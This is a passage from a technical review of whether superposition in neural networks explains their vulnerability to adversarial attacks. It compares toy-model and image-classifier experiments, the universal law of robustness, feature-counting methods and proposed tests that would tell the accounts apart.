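At both widths, robust accuracy fell as the number of classes per dimension rose. Stevinson and colleagues also conclude that extra width improves robustness when this ratio stays the same. But in the first row, the wider network is 6.7 points less robust, which contradicts this conclusion.

Superposition can't explain that difference, because neither network in the first row needs it. Some of the errors may be inputs that the network misclassified before the attack, and others may be near-ties in which the attack changed the true class. If each class has a single number, an attack of size 0.2 can shift the difference between two classes by up to 0.28, and near-ties are probably more common among five classes than between two. The figures have no error margins and cover only two widths, so they are weak evidence that width helps at a fixed ratio.

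These results are much stronger evidence that width helps when the task stays about the same size. Robust accuracy was 11.1% with eight classes in two dimensions and 87.2% in five dimensions, even though that task had ten classes.

The lower rows also suggest that the ratio F/m alone does not determine robustness. At four features per dimension, the Welch bound gives a minimum gain of 2 at any width, but the wider network was three times as accurate under attack. This may be because the gain is an average over all features, while an attacker can target the two classes that are easiest to confuse. Among eight directions in a plane, some pair must be 45 degrees apart or less, whereas five dimensions have room for 40 directions that are all at least 60 degrees apart.

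Overlap does not always create a weakness, either. Take three classes in a plane, with directions 120 degrees apart. If the totals are a₁, a₂ and a₃, the first two scores are

score 1 = a₁ − (a₂ + a₃)/2

score 2 = a₂ − (a₁ + a₃)/2

The scores for classes 1 and 2 differ by 1.5 × (a₁ − a₂), and the same holds for every other pair. The class with the largest total therefore always has the highest score, so no attack can succeed even though every pair of directions overlaps. The same arrangement works for any number of classes F in F − 1 dimensions. With F − 2 or fewer dimensions, some changes to the totals change which class has the largest total but leave the layer's state the same, so the network must get some inputs wrong. Stevinson and colleagues conclude that superposition is sufficient for vulnerability, but this calculation, which is not theirs, shows that their conclusion has exceptions.

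Stevinson and colleagues also compared the attacks that PGD found with the best attack according to their formula. The cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones, was 0.97 for six classes in two dimensions and 0.92 for 90 classes in 30 dimensions. This match is less informative than it looks, because the attacks should agree in any linear network, with or without superposition. The formula gives the gradient of the difference between two scores, and PGD follows gradients. Shi and colleagues also note that the formula alone doesn't establish superposition as the source of the vulnerability.

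Stevinson and colleagues ran two further experiments with the width and the number of classes fixed. In one, they forced one class's direction to stay perpendicular to all the others during training. Attacks between the other classes then did not change that class's inputs. In the other, they changed which inputs tended to be active together. When the inputs were independent, separately trained networks arranged their classes differently, and only 5% of attacks on one network also worked on another. When the inputs were strongly correlated, the networks learned nearly the same arrangement, and 98% of attacks transferred. The arrangement of directions therefore affects which attacks work. Neither experiment measured whether less overlap reduces the number of successful attacks.

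### Widening the last layer of an image classifier

For their main test on images, Stevinson and colleagues trained vision transformers on CIFAR-10, with a narrow layer of two, three, five or ten dimensions inserted just before the output. The network computed its scores for the ten classes from this layer. They trained five networks of each width and used no adversarial training. They attacked the networks with an ℓ∞ budget of 2/255, a quarter of the usual size for this dataset, and also tested them on images with ordinary corruptions such as blur and noise.

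| Dimensions in the last layer | Clean accuracy | Accuracy on corrupted images | Robust accuracy | Robust accuracy as a share of clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 57.6% | 50.2% | 11.5% | 20.0% |
| 3 | 78.2% | 66.5% | 12.9% | 16.5% |
| 5 | 87.5% | 74.8% | 13.4% | 15.3% |
| 10 | 89.1% | 77.2% | 13.8% | 15.5% |

Widening the layer from two dimensions to ten raised clean accuracy by 31.5 points but robust accuracy by only 2.3. Stevinson and colleagues take this as evidence that the vulnerability isn't simply due to a lack of capacity. They argue that if it were, robust accuracy would have changed along with clean accuracy, as accuracy on corrupted images did.

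The same numbers also count against superposition as an explanation. The average overlap between class directions (their absolute cosine similarity) fell from 0.61 with two dimensions to 0.12 with ten, which is enough for every class to have its own dimension. Yet attacks still succeeded on most images, so removing nearly all the superposition at this layer barely helped. The last column of the table counts against the explanation more strongly, because the share of correctly classified images that withstood the attack was slightly lower in the widest network than in the narrowest.

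An attack that makes a network classify a truck as a car also raises or lowers the scores of other classes, such as horse and ship. In the networks with two dimensions, the overlaps between class directions predicted these side effects well, with a correlation of 0.89. With ten dimensions, the correlation was only 0.16, but the attacks were about as successful. It therefore seems that interference between classes shapes an attack when it is present, but that other weaknesses are enough for the attack to succeed without it.

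Those weaknesses could include superposition in earlier layers. The experiment changed only the layer before the output, adding about 3,000 parameters to a network with more than 20 million. The rest of the transformer had a width of 384 and could have represented far more than 384 features. The experiment therefore tests whether crowding among the ten classes causes the vulnerability, but not whether a wider network would be more robust or whether adversarial training could make better use of the extra dimensions.

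A nominally wide layer can also squeeze its classes into a few dimensions. Stevinson and colleagues trained transformers without the narrow layer and varied the weight decay, a penalty on large weights. As they raised the penalty from 0.1 to 2.0, the number of dimensions that accounted for 95% of the variation in the final representation fell from 29 to 6, out of 384 available. The correlation between overlaps and side effects rose from 0.14 to 0.79, much as it did in the networks with a narrow layer.

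### How adversarial training changes the number of features

Gorton and Lewis tested Elhage and colleagues' prediction that robustness reduces superposition, using toy networks that compressed 100 features into 20 dimensions. Half of the training loss came from attacked inputs, with each attack a tenth the size of the input. Adversarial training reduced the number of features per dimension, and the average overlap between features was about twice as large in an ordinary network as in a robust one. The adversarially trained networks were often more robust than expected from their level of superposition, so the arrangement of the features probably matters as well as their number.

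Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, examined which features such a network drops. He used the same toy network but made 30 of the features thirty times as strong as the other 70. The adversarially trained network dropped exactly the 70 weak features at all four levels of sparsity he tested. At the two sparsest levels, the ordinary network kept all 100. Elimadi concludes that adversarial training reduces superposition because it removes features that are easy to attack, which leaves fewer to fit into the same space.

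The features in this experiment were almost certain to divide this way. At the sparsest level, an attack has a length of about 1 and an active weak feature has a strength of about 0.19, so the attacker can erase or imitate any weak feature. The network also adds little to its squared error by dropping one. Elimadi also chose the range of sparsity in which adversarial training consistently removed more features than ordinary training. The width stayed at 20 dimensions, so the experiment doesn't show whether a wider network would have kept the weak features.

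In real networks, researchers estimate the features with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to reconstruct a layer's activations by adding up a few directions from a large dictionary. Gorton and Lewis trained sparse autoencoders on ResNet-18 networks that other researchers had adversarially trained on ImageNet, with ℓ2 budgets of 0, 1, 3 and 5. With a fixed number of directions per input, the autoencoders reconstructed the activations of the more robust networks more accurately. Gorton and Lewis interpret this as evidence of less superposition, because superposition should make activations harder to reconstruct. They could think of no other cause, but Shi and colleagues object that nobody has ruled out alternatives. For example, a robust network's activations might vary in fewer ways.

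Gorton and Lewis also found that, in the network's last stage, PGD attacks activated 2.8 times as many of the autoencoder's features as clean images did. This fits the idea that attackers combine many small changes, but a simpler one-step attack activated only 2% more features there than clean images did.

Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, found that adversarial training can also increase the number of features. They, too, used sparse autoencoders, but they calculated each feature's share of the total activation and combined the shares into an effective number of features:

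effective features = exp( −Σ sᵢ ln sᵢ )

Here sᵢ is feature i's share of the activation. Four features with equal shares count as four, but if one has 70% and the others 10% each, they count as about 2.6. In toy networks with known features, this measure correlated at 0.94 with the value calculated directly from the weights.

Bereska and colleagues then trained networks of different widths against PGD attacks with increasing budgets r. For each network, they fitted a line to the effective number of features as a function of r, and divided the line's slope by the number of features at r = 0. A result of 1 means that raising r by 0.1 adds 10% of the number at r = 0.

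| Network | Narrow | Wide |
|---|---|---|
| One hidden layer, MNIST | negative slopes with 8 to 32 neurons | positive slopes with 128 to 512 neurons |
| One convolutional layer, MNIST | negative slopes with 8 filters | positive slopes with 64 filters |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | almost no change at a quarter of the normal width | slopes approaching 80 at twice the normal width |

Across the single-layer networks, the slope rose by about 0.22 for each unit increase in the natural logarithm of the width. That is a rise of 0.9 between 8 and 512 neurons, which at r = 0.3 makes a difference of 27% of the original number of features. In ResNet-18, the slope rose by 31 per unit, or about 65 between the narrowest and widest networks. This slope is less extreme than it looks because CIFAR-10 attacks are much smaller. At a budget of 8/255, a slope of 80 adds about 2.5 times the original number of features.

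Task difficulty had the opposite effect. Adversarial training could double the number of features in networks that distinguished only two classes, but with ten classes it could remove up to 60% of them. Bereska and colleagues conclude that adversarial training adds features when a network has spare capacity and removes them when capacity is scarce. This could reconcile their results with those of Gorton and Lewis, since a ResNet-18 probably has little spare capacity when it has to distinguish 1,000 classes of ImageNet photographs.

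### Limits of the feature counts

A sparse autoencoder may split one feature into several or merge several into one, so Bereska and colleagues recommend using their measure only for comparisons. Even comparisons can be misleading, because the autoencoder has a fixed penalty on activity that matters less when a network's activations are larger. If adversarial training enlarges the activations, the network could seem to have more features than before. Gorton and Lewis reduced this problem by rescaling each network's activations before training the autoencoder.

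Failed training, rather than overlap, could explain the decline in feature counts in narrow networks. If some of the networks with eight neurons gave the same answer for every image, as Mądry and colleagues' smallest networks did, they would need hardly any features.

For ResNet-18, the overall slope averages over large differences between layers. Adversarial training cut the number of features in the early layers by up to half but increased it up to fourfold in the deepest layers. Bereska and colleagues gave layers with more parameters more weight in the average, so the deep layers affect it more. Extra capacity may not help most in those layers, though. Huang, Wang and colleagues found that narrowing the last stage of a different residual network made it more robust.

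Some patterns have no explanation yet. With three classes, mild adversarial training increased the number of features, but stronger training reduced it below the starting level. The results were also statistically clearer for convolutional networks than for fully connected ones. The ResNet-18 trend is based on only four widths.

### More features or more room

The superposition account explains why a narrow network might lose features during adversarial training. Once a layer is wide enough to give every useful feature its own direction, the account predicts that robustness requires no further change, so it doesn't explain why a wide network would add features.

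This suggests that robust networks might also need more width to represent more features. Suppose an ordinary network represents 200 features in 100 dimensions. If overlap is the problem, a robust network could spread the same 200 features over 200 dimensions. But robustness might instead require 400 features, because the network has to recognize a cat from many separate clues when an attacker can disguise some of them. With 200 dimensions, that network would be as crowded as the original. Both explanations imply twice the width, so measuring only size and robust accuracy cannot distinguish between them.

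Bereska and colleagues found an increase in features in wide networks, which favours the second explanation. They suggest that the additional features are defensive, but they did not identify what any of them represent. Wu, Chen and colleagues' experiments also favour this explanation, since extra width made their well-tuned networks more accurate but not more stable. Looser packing should make answers harder to change, so extra features could more easily account for this result.

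A network may also use extra width to represent more features even without adversarial training, as the toy networks of Elhage and colleagues did. Stevinson and colleagues expect something similar in large language models, because text contains a long tail of useful concepts. They note that larger models need larger sparse autoencoders.

However, more features do not necessarily mean more superposition. If a layer with 512 neurons goes from 100 effective features to 200, all 200 can still have perpendicular directions. The slopes measure the relative change in the number of features, so a positive slope alone does not show that a robust network has more superposition. Bereska and colleagues present their results as contradicting the idea that superposition causes vulnerability. The results do contradict the prediction that adversarial training always reduces the number of features, but a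 wide network could add features in unused dimensions and still be vulnerable wherever its features overlap.

Both explanations can also be true of the same network. ResNet-18 lost features in its early layers and gained them in its later ones, so robustness may require more room in some layers and more features in others.

### Reducing overlap without adding width

Shi and colleagues raise a more general objection to the evidence from synthetic tasks. The strongest result, that no attacks succeeded when m = F, comes from making the layer wide enough for all the classes. This removes the overlap but also gives the network more capacity. Adding classes with m fixed increases the overlap but also makes the task harder. In a linear network with many more classes than dimensions, the overlap can't be removed without changing one of those numbers.

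Gorton and Lewis's toy experiments partly answer this objection, because they kept 100 features and 20 dimensions and varied superposition by changing how often each feature was active. Under the attacks that Elhage and colleagues had designed, vulnerability rose almost exactly in line with the number of features per dimension, with a correlation of 0.99, and network size can't explain that rise. But sparser inputs also differ from dense ones in other ways, and the networks trained on sparser inputs were reconstructing more of the features.

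In an exception to this trend, vulnerability to gradient attacks dropped when the networks arranged their features in opposite pairs, even though they were representing more features than they had dimensions. Two opposite features interfere only negatively, and a ReLU removes negative signals. A network can therefore become more robust by rearranging its features, without becoming wider.

Adversarial training changes the overlap without changing the width or the data distribution. But it can't isolate the effect of overlap, because it optimizes for robustness directly and may achieve it in several ways at once. A decisive experiment would reduce the overlap inside a trained image classifier, keep its width and clean accuracy the same, and then attack the classifier. Shi and colleagues regard the outcome as an open question, and Gorton and Lewis know of no method for controlling superposition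 in real networks.

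## Does superposition explain the theoretical bounds?

For a two-layer network, the universal law and the superposition account give the same formula if the network stores each training point as a separate feature. In one special case, the arguments for the formula are also the same. In general, neither result implies the other, and their predictions differ when label noise, the number of features or the overlap between features changes.

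### Two routes to √(n/k)

For a two-layer network with k neurons and n training points, the universal law's bound is about √(n/k). A layer with m dimensions that represents F features magnifies an attack by at least √(F/m). If the hidden layer stores every training point as its own feature, then F = n and m = k, so this bound is also √(n/k). With 60,000 training points and 763 neurons, both formulas give 8.9. This match comes from comparing the two formulas, and neither Bubeck and Sellke nor Elhage and colleagues propose it.

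The smoothest networks are consistent with this explanation. In the network with one neuron per training point and a Lipschitz constant of 10, no two neurons are active at the same time, so there is no superposition. If there are fewer neurons than points, some points have to share neurons.

The match also extends to label noise. Correct labels usually follow a pattern, so a network needs to store only the exceptions individually. If a share η of the n labels is wrong, there are ηn exceptions. Storing each as a feature gives a minimum gain of √(ηn/k), as long as the exceptions outnumber the k neurons. For a perfect fit, the universal law's bound is σ√(n/k), where σ² = 4η(1 − η). When η is small, this is about 2√(ηn/k), so it grows with noise, data and width in the same way as the feature formula. With a tenth of 60,000 labels wrong and 763 neurons, the feature formula gives 2.8 and the law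 gives 5.3, ignoring constant factors.

### Can a training point be a feature?

A feature such as "this is training image number 4,071" would be very rare. In *Superposition, Memorization, and Double Descent* (2023), Henighan, Carter and colleagues found that networks sometimes use such features. They trained the toy networks of Elhage and colleagues on limited datasets. Each input had 10,000 features, each zero 99.9% of the time, and the network had to compress the input into two dimensions and then reconstruct it.

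With few training examples, the directions of the 10,000 features looked randomly scattered, but the hidden states of the training examples formed a regular polygon with one corner per example. With many examples, five of the features formed a pentagon and the network largely ignored the rest. In between, adding data first raised the test error and then lowered it.

Adam Jermyn replicated these results and investigated what determines the change. Networks trained at very different levels of sparsity began to learn general features once each feature had appeared in the data about ten times, although the pattern was less clean in wider networks. In another experiment, Jermyn included one of the 30,000 training examples five times. The network stored that example alongside four general features, in place of the usual fifth. This did not happen when the example appeared only two or three times.

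These experiments support the idea that training points can be features when data are scarce, so setting F equal to n is reasonable in that case. When data are plentiful, F is the number of general features and stops growing with n, while the universal law's bound keeps growing. A mislabelled photograph that appears once might get its own feature, but only if training continues until the network fits every label.

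Henighan and colleagues call their study very preliminary, and they chose a setting that would show the effect at its most extreme. They did not test the networks with adversarial attacks, but the geometry suggests that memorized examples would be fragile. In a polygon with 700 corners, about the largest their networks formed, neighbouring corners are only half a degree apart.

### A case in which the arguments are the same

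Suppose there are as many training points as input dimensions, and the points have length 1 and are perpendicular to one another. Every input is then a sum of training points at various strengths. Moving the input by a distance r changes the list of strengths by exactly r, so an attack on the input is equivalent to an attack of the same size on the features.

A layer of k neurons responds only to the part of the input that lies in a k-dimensional subspace. A training point's capacity, in the sense of Scherlis and colleagues, is the share of its squared length inside this subspace. The capacities of the n training points add up to k, so the average is k/n. A linear readout that returns each point at full strength therefore has a root-mean-square gain of at least √(n/k).

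Crowding explains Bubeck, Li and Nagaraj's bound for n close to d, because their proof relies on the same fact. The k neurons shrink the distances between points by a factor of about √(k/d). The argument also covers non-linear readouts, because no later processing can restore a distance that the first layer has removed. For perpendicular points, it requires only a fair number of points with each label, and none of the labels need to be wrong. With 784 points in 784 dimensions and 196 neurons, the Lipschitz constant must be at least of order 2.

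The argument fails when training points far outnumber input dimensions, as they do in nearly all practical datasets. An attacker who alters a 784-pixel image controls only 784 numbers and can't set 60,000 strengths separately, so most of the attacks that the gain formula allows are impossible. A layer with 7,481 neurons can also preserve every direction in the input, so it doesn't have to bring any two images closer together. The universal law still gives a bound of 2.8 at that width, because a network of that size can compute too few different smooth functions to match every possible set of noisy labels.

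### Does the projected lookup table use superposition?

Bubeck and Sellke's smaller lookup tables are a useful test case because they come close to the law's bound and their structure is fully known. In the earlier example, projecting the inputs from 784 dimensions to 98 before placing the bumps made the function 2.8 times as steep.

Under the definition of superposition that Shi and colleagues use, the features' directions must overlap, and a single decoder must be able to recover each feature to a chosen accuracy. If the training points are the features and only one is present at a time, the projected table meets both conditions. Random points in 98 dimensions have typical dot products of about 0.1, so their directions overlap, and the bumps still identify each point.

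However, the pixels meet the same conditions before projection, since 60,000 points can't all be perpendicular to each other in 784 dimensions either. The answer therefore depends on whether we count before or after the projection.

| Stage of the lookup table | Dimensions | Training points per dimension | Square root of that number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixels | 784 | 77 | 8.7 |
| Projected inputs | 98 | 612 | 25 |
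| Bumps | 60,000 | 1 | 1 |

None of these square roots is 2.8. The steepness depends on the ratio between two stages, not on the number of features per dimension. It is √(612/77), which is the same as √(784/98), the factor by which the projection shrinks distances. In the special case above, the input holds exactly one training point per dimension, so the ratio equals the number of features per dimension and the two formulas agree.

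So the projected table counts as superposition by this definition, but calling it that doesn't explain its slope. In both accounts, though, compression, whether through superposition or some other route, brings inputs closer together, so a function must be steeper to tell them apart.

### Why neither result implies the other

The universal law doesn't depend on superposition. Its proof doesn't use features, layers or directions, and it applies to any model whose output varies smoothly with a limited number of bounded parameters. A polynomial with bounded coefficients can meet these conditions, although it has no hidden layer in which features could overlap.

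The superposition account does not depend on noisy labels or a limited dataset. Elhage and colleagues' toy networks had unlimited data and only had to reproduce their inputs, so the universal law gives no bound for them. The networks still became more vulnerable to adversarial attacks as superposition formed.

Henighan and colleagues' results suggest a possible connection. Networks often do worst on new data when they are just large enough to fit noisy labels, and their toy networks showed a similar peak in test error without any label noise. Henighan and colleagues attribute the peak to compression, since two dimensions can't hold 10,000 features without some error. A layer too narrow for a task's features may therefore make part of the task behave like noise, which the network can fit only one example at a time. This would fit Bubeck and Sellke's suggestion of treating the difficult part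 of a dataset as noise.

Bubeck and Sellke's theorem doesn't cover tasks without true label noise, because the model class might then contain a smooth function that is perfectly accurate, and no lower bound on size could hold. Whether a narrow network can compute such a function depends on the task. Basing a version of the law of robustness on superposition would require a proof that a narrow network can't compute one. That proof would need assumptions about the features, which the current theorem doesn't include.

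### Deep, narrow networks

If superposition causes vulnerability and narrow layers have more of it, then deep, narrow networks should be less robust than shallow, wide ones of similar size. Huang, Lu and colleagues found the opposite for residual networks that used the same amount of computation. Their result is an objection to the superposition account but not to the universal law, whose bound depends mainly on the number of parameters.

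One reply is that the total number of neurons may matter more than the width of each layer. Suppose a network with 500 neurons must represent 1,000 features. It could have two layers of 250 neurons or ten layers of 50. If each layer handles a different part of the features, both designs have two features per neuron, so depth makes no difference.

The reply works only if layers can divide the features among themselves. If each layer has to pass on everything that later layers will need, a narrow layer must hold more information per neuron than a wide one. With 100 features to pass on, a layer of 250 neurons has more neurons than features, but a layer of 50 has to store two features per neuron. If the narrow design were still more robust, that would count against the idea that dense storage makes a network fragile.

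For residual networks, this answer is stronger than the reply. Each block adds its output to a set of channels shared across a whole stage of the network, so those channels have to carry whatever later blocks use. Narrowing a stage leaves less room for all of its blocks.

The evidence still does not refute the superposition account, because Huang, Lu and colleagues did not measure features or their overlap. A narrow network may have represented fewer features, with no more overlap than in a wide one. Part of the gain may also have come from a smaller last stage rather than from depth. Depth could also improve robustness for a separate reason, such as by allowing a network to filter out interference in several steps. The result does show that the narrower of two networks is not always the less robust one.

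### Storing features and computing with them

The gain formula covers features that a layer stores and reads back. Networks also have to compute new features from old ones, which theory shows takes much more room. Shi and colleagues review the results for Boolean features, which are either present or absent.

Storing many such features takes a width proportional only to the logarithm of their number, if few are present at once, but computing them is harder. Adler and Shavit considered networks that compute a set of AND functions, each true when two given features are both present. They required a design whose parameters can be set to produce the outputs in any order. A million outputs have 1,000,000! possible orders, so the parameters must hold the roughly 18.5 million bits needed to specify one. With one layer of m × m weights and one bit per weight, m has to be about 4,300.

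Adler and Shavit's bound uses the same kind of argument as the universal law. Both count the different functions that a design must be able to compute and compare that number with how many its parameters can specify. This counting gives a parameter requirement for superposition, which the geometry of overlapping directions does not. But Adler and Shavit's bound concerns correct outputs on ordinary inputs, with no attacker and no Lipschitz constant, so it doesn't lead to the universal law's √(nd/p).

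Another set of results shows more directly how an attacker raises the required width. In *Two Geometries of Computation in Superposition*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) calculated the width at which a layer with random feature directions can compute the AND of every pair of features. When *a* features are active in a layer with *m* dimensions, the typical interference is about √(*a*/*m*). For 10 active features out of 10,000, their formulas give a threshold between about 1,150 and 1,840 dimensions for computing all 50 million ANDs, depending on how strictly they count errors and how they set the neurons' biases.

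These thresholds assume the active features are a random selection. Their overlaps with a given readout then have mixed signs and mostly cancel. With 1,600 dimensions and 10 active features, the interference is typically about 0.08. An attacker can instead choose 10 features whose overlaps all have the same sign, so that typical overlaps of 1/40 add up to 0.25. Reducing this to 0.08 takes ten times the width, or 16,000 dimensions, which is more than enough to give all 10,000 features a dimension of their own.

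Shi and colleagues report the general version of this difference. A single linear map that reads back every combination of *a* active features needs a width nearly proportional to *a*², whereas the thresholds for random combinations grow in proportion to *a*. The gap is the extra width needed to withstand the worst combination. This gap depends heavily on the readout, because a decoder that searches for the sparsest explanation of a layer's state can recover every combination with a width proportional to *a*, up to a logarithmic factor. An ordinary network layer does not perform this search.

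The theory therefore strengthens the case that superposition makes robustness harder to achieve. Unlike in the universal law, however, this difficulty doesn't depend on the number of training examples or on label noise. It grows with the number of features active at once and hardly at all with the total number of features.

Pressure against large errors may not always reduce the sharing of neurons among features. Shi and colleagues describe experiments by Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim, who trained networks with 50 neurons to apply a ReLU to each of 100 features. With squared error, the networks handled half the features and ignored the others. With the fourth power of the error, which penalizes large errors more heavily, they handled all 100. Each feature used five to seven neurons, and each neuron served 10 to 12 features. Adversarial training also penalizes the worst errors, so it might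 lead to more sharing in tasks like this. But the experiments had no attacker, and an attack would make sharing more harmful.

### What if most neurons have one main job?

Much of the interest in superposition came from neurons that seemed to respond to several unrelated things. Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026) that such neurons are much rarer than researchers had thought. Preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B treated the positive and negative sides of each neuron's activation separately. Cammarata estimates that about 90% of these sides have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% remain unexplained.

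Cammarata also retrained InceptionV1, the image classifier in which he and Chris Olah had found the best-known example of superposition. Almost none of the neurons in the original network's last layer were easy to interpret. After he changed the architecture but kept the size and training data the same, 99–100% were. He then trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. Neurons in the smaller versions covered broader concepts, such as many kinds of car, rather than combining unrelated ones.

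Two other papers reached similar conclusions about language models. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) found that a neuron adds two unrelated concepts to the model's output at once in at most about 1% of sampled cases. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) found that most neurons in another Qwen model have a single or clearly dominant role, though some have several unrelated roles.

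If these findings hold generally, they weaken one version of the superposition account. A small network with broad concepts has fewer features rather than more crowded ones. It might fail under attack because it can't make fine distinctions, and a larger network would be more robust because it has more concepts. This would fit Wu, Chen and colleagues' finding that extra width made well-tuned networks more accurate but not more stable. The universal law would be unaffected, since it doesn't depend on what neurons represent.

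But a neuron with one job can still take part in superposition. In a transformer, each layer's neurons add their outputs to a shared set of dimensions called the residual stream, which later layers take as input. Llama 3 8B has 14,336 neurons in each layer and a stream of 4,096 dimensions. That is 3.5 neurons per dimension, so the neurons' output directions would have to overlap even if every neuron had only one job. The gain formula gives a minimum gain of 1.9 for this ratio.

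Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects models that are close to full capacity to use compression in the stream but not among the neurons. She argues that superposition everywhere would cause too much interference and that compression is much more necessary in the stream. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, argue that even with a perfect list of features, information has to pass through the narrow stream, so features that never occur together in real text can still have strong connections. An attacker could look for inputs that activate both features.

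If the crowding is in the stream, m in the gain formula should be the width of the stream. Widening the stream would then relieve the crowding, but adding neurons to each layer would add parameters without relieving it.

Attacks might still exploit weak signals in a model with clean neurons. When Tigges and colleagues switched off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations, the model's loss rose by only 2.9%. These activations therefore matter little on ordinary text, but the result doesn't show what happens when an attacker makes them add up.

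### Predictions that differ

Under both accounts, larger networks can be more robust, so another plot of robust accuracy against size would not distinguish between them. The table lists changes for which their predictions differ.

| Change | Universal law | Superposition account |
|---|---|---|
| More wrong labels, all of them fitted | A smooth fit needs more parameters | No change, unless each wrong label becomes a feature |
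| More training examples with noisy labels but the same features | A smooth fit needs more parameters | No change once each feature appears often enough |
| More features, with n, d and noise fixed | No change | Robustness needs a wider layer |
| Less overlap, with the number of parameters fixed | No change | The network becomes more robust |

The law is a lower bound, so "no change" here means only that the bound stays the same. Robustness could still change for reasons the law does not cover.

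Label noise is the easiest of these to vary. When a network fits all its labels, the number of parameters that the law requires for a given Lipschitz constant is proportional to σ². Raising the share of wrong labels from 1% to 10% raises σ² from 0.04 to 0.36, so the smallest network that can fit the labels smoothly should become about nine times as large. But if networks store wrong labels as separate features, the superposition account also predicts growth. A clearer test is to remove the noise, or to stop training before the network fits it. The law then requires no extra parameters, while superposition should still make narrow networks fragile. Bartoldson and colleagues ran experiments close to this test and found that larger networks were still more robust, but that result does not favor superposition over other explanations.

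To vary the number of features, researchers would need synthetic data in which they know all the features. They could raise the number of features that matter from 100 to 400 while keeping the number of examples, the input dimension and the noise constant. If the superposition account is right, a layer would have to become four times as wide to keep the same gain. But having more features could also make a network easier to attack, even if none of them overlap. The experiment should therefore include layers wide enough to give every feature its own dimension. If robustness also falls in those layers as features are added, overlap is not the cause.

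The most direct test would be to change the overlap while keeping the number of parameters fixed. Shi and colleagues describe a method by Kong and colleagues that could do this. It splits each neuron into several with fewer connections, which widens the layer without changing the number of non-zero weights. On Boolean tasks, this reduced the mixing of features in single neurons and improved accuracy, and splitting the connections at random worked nearly as well. A random split doesn't depend on the training data, so the effective number of parameters, as Kumar and colleagues count it, stays the same, and so does the law's bound. If the split networks were also harder to attack at equal clean accuracy, the number of parameters could not explain the difference.

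Another test would be to compare the robustness of Cammarata's two versions of InceptionV1, which have the same size and training data but very different neurons. If the mixed neurons in the original reflect harmful overlap, the version with cleaner neurons should withstand attacks better. That result would suggest, but not prove, that overlap reduces robustness, because the changes to the architecture could affect robustness in other ways.

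Any such test needs a suitable measure of overlap. Elhage and colleagues estimated the number of features per dimension from the squared size of a layer's weights. This works in their toy networks, which use the same weights to store features and to read them. In an ordinary ReLU network without biases, doubling the weights of one layer and halving those of the next leaves every output unchanged but makes the first layer's measure four times as large. A measure based on the angles between features avoids this problem but requires knowing the features' directions.
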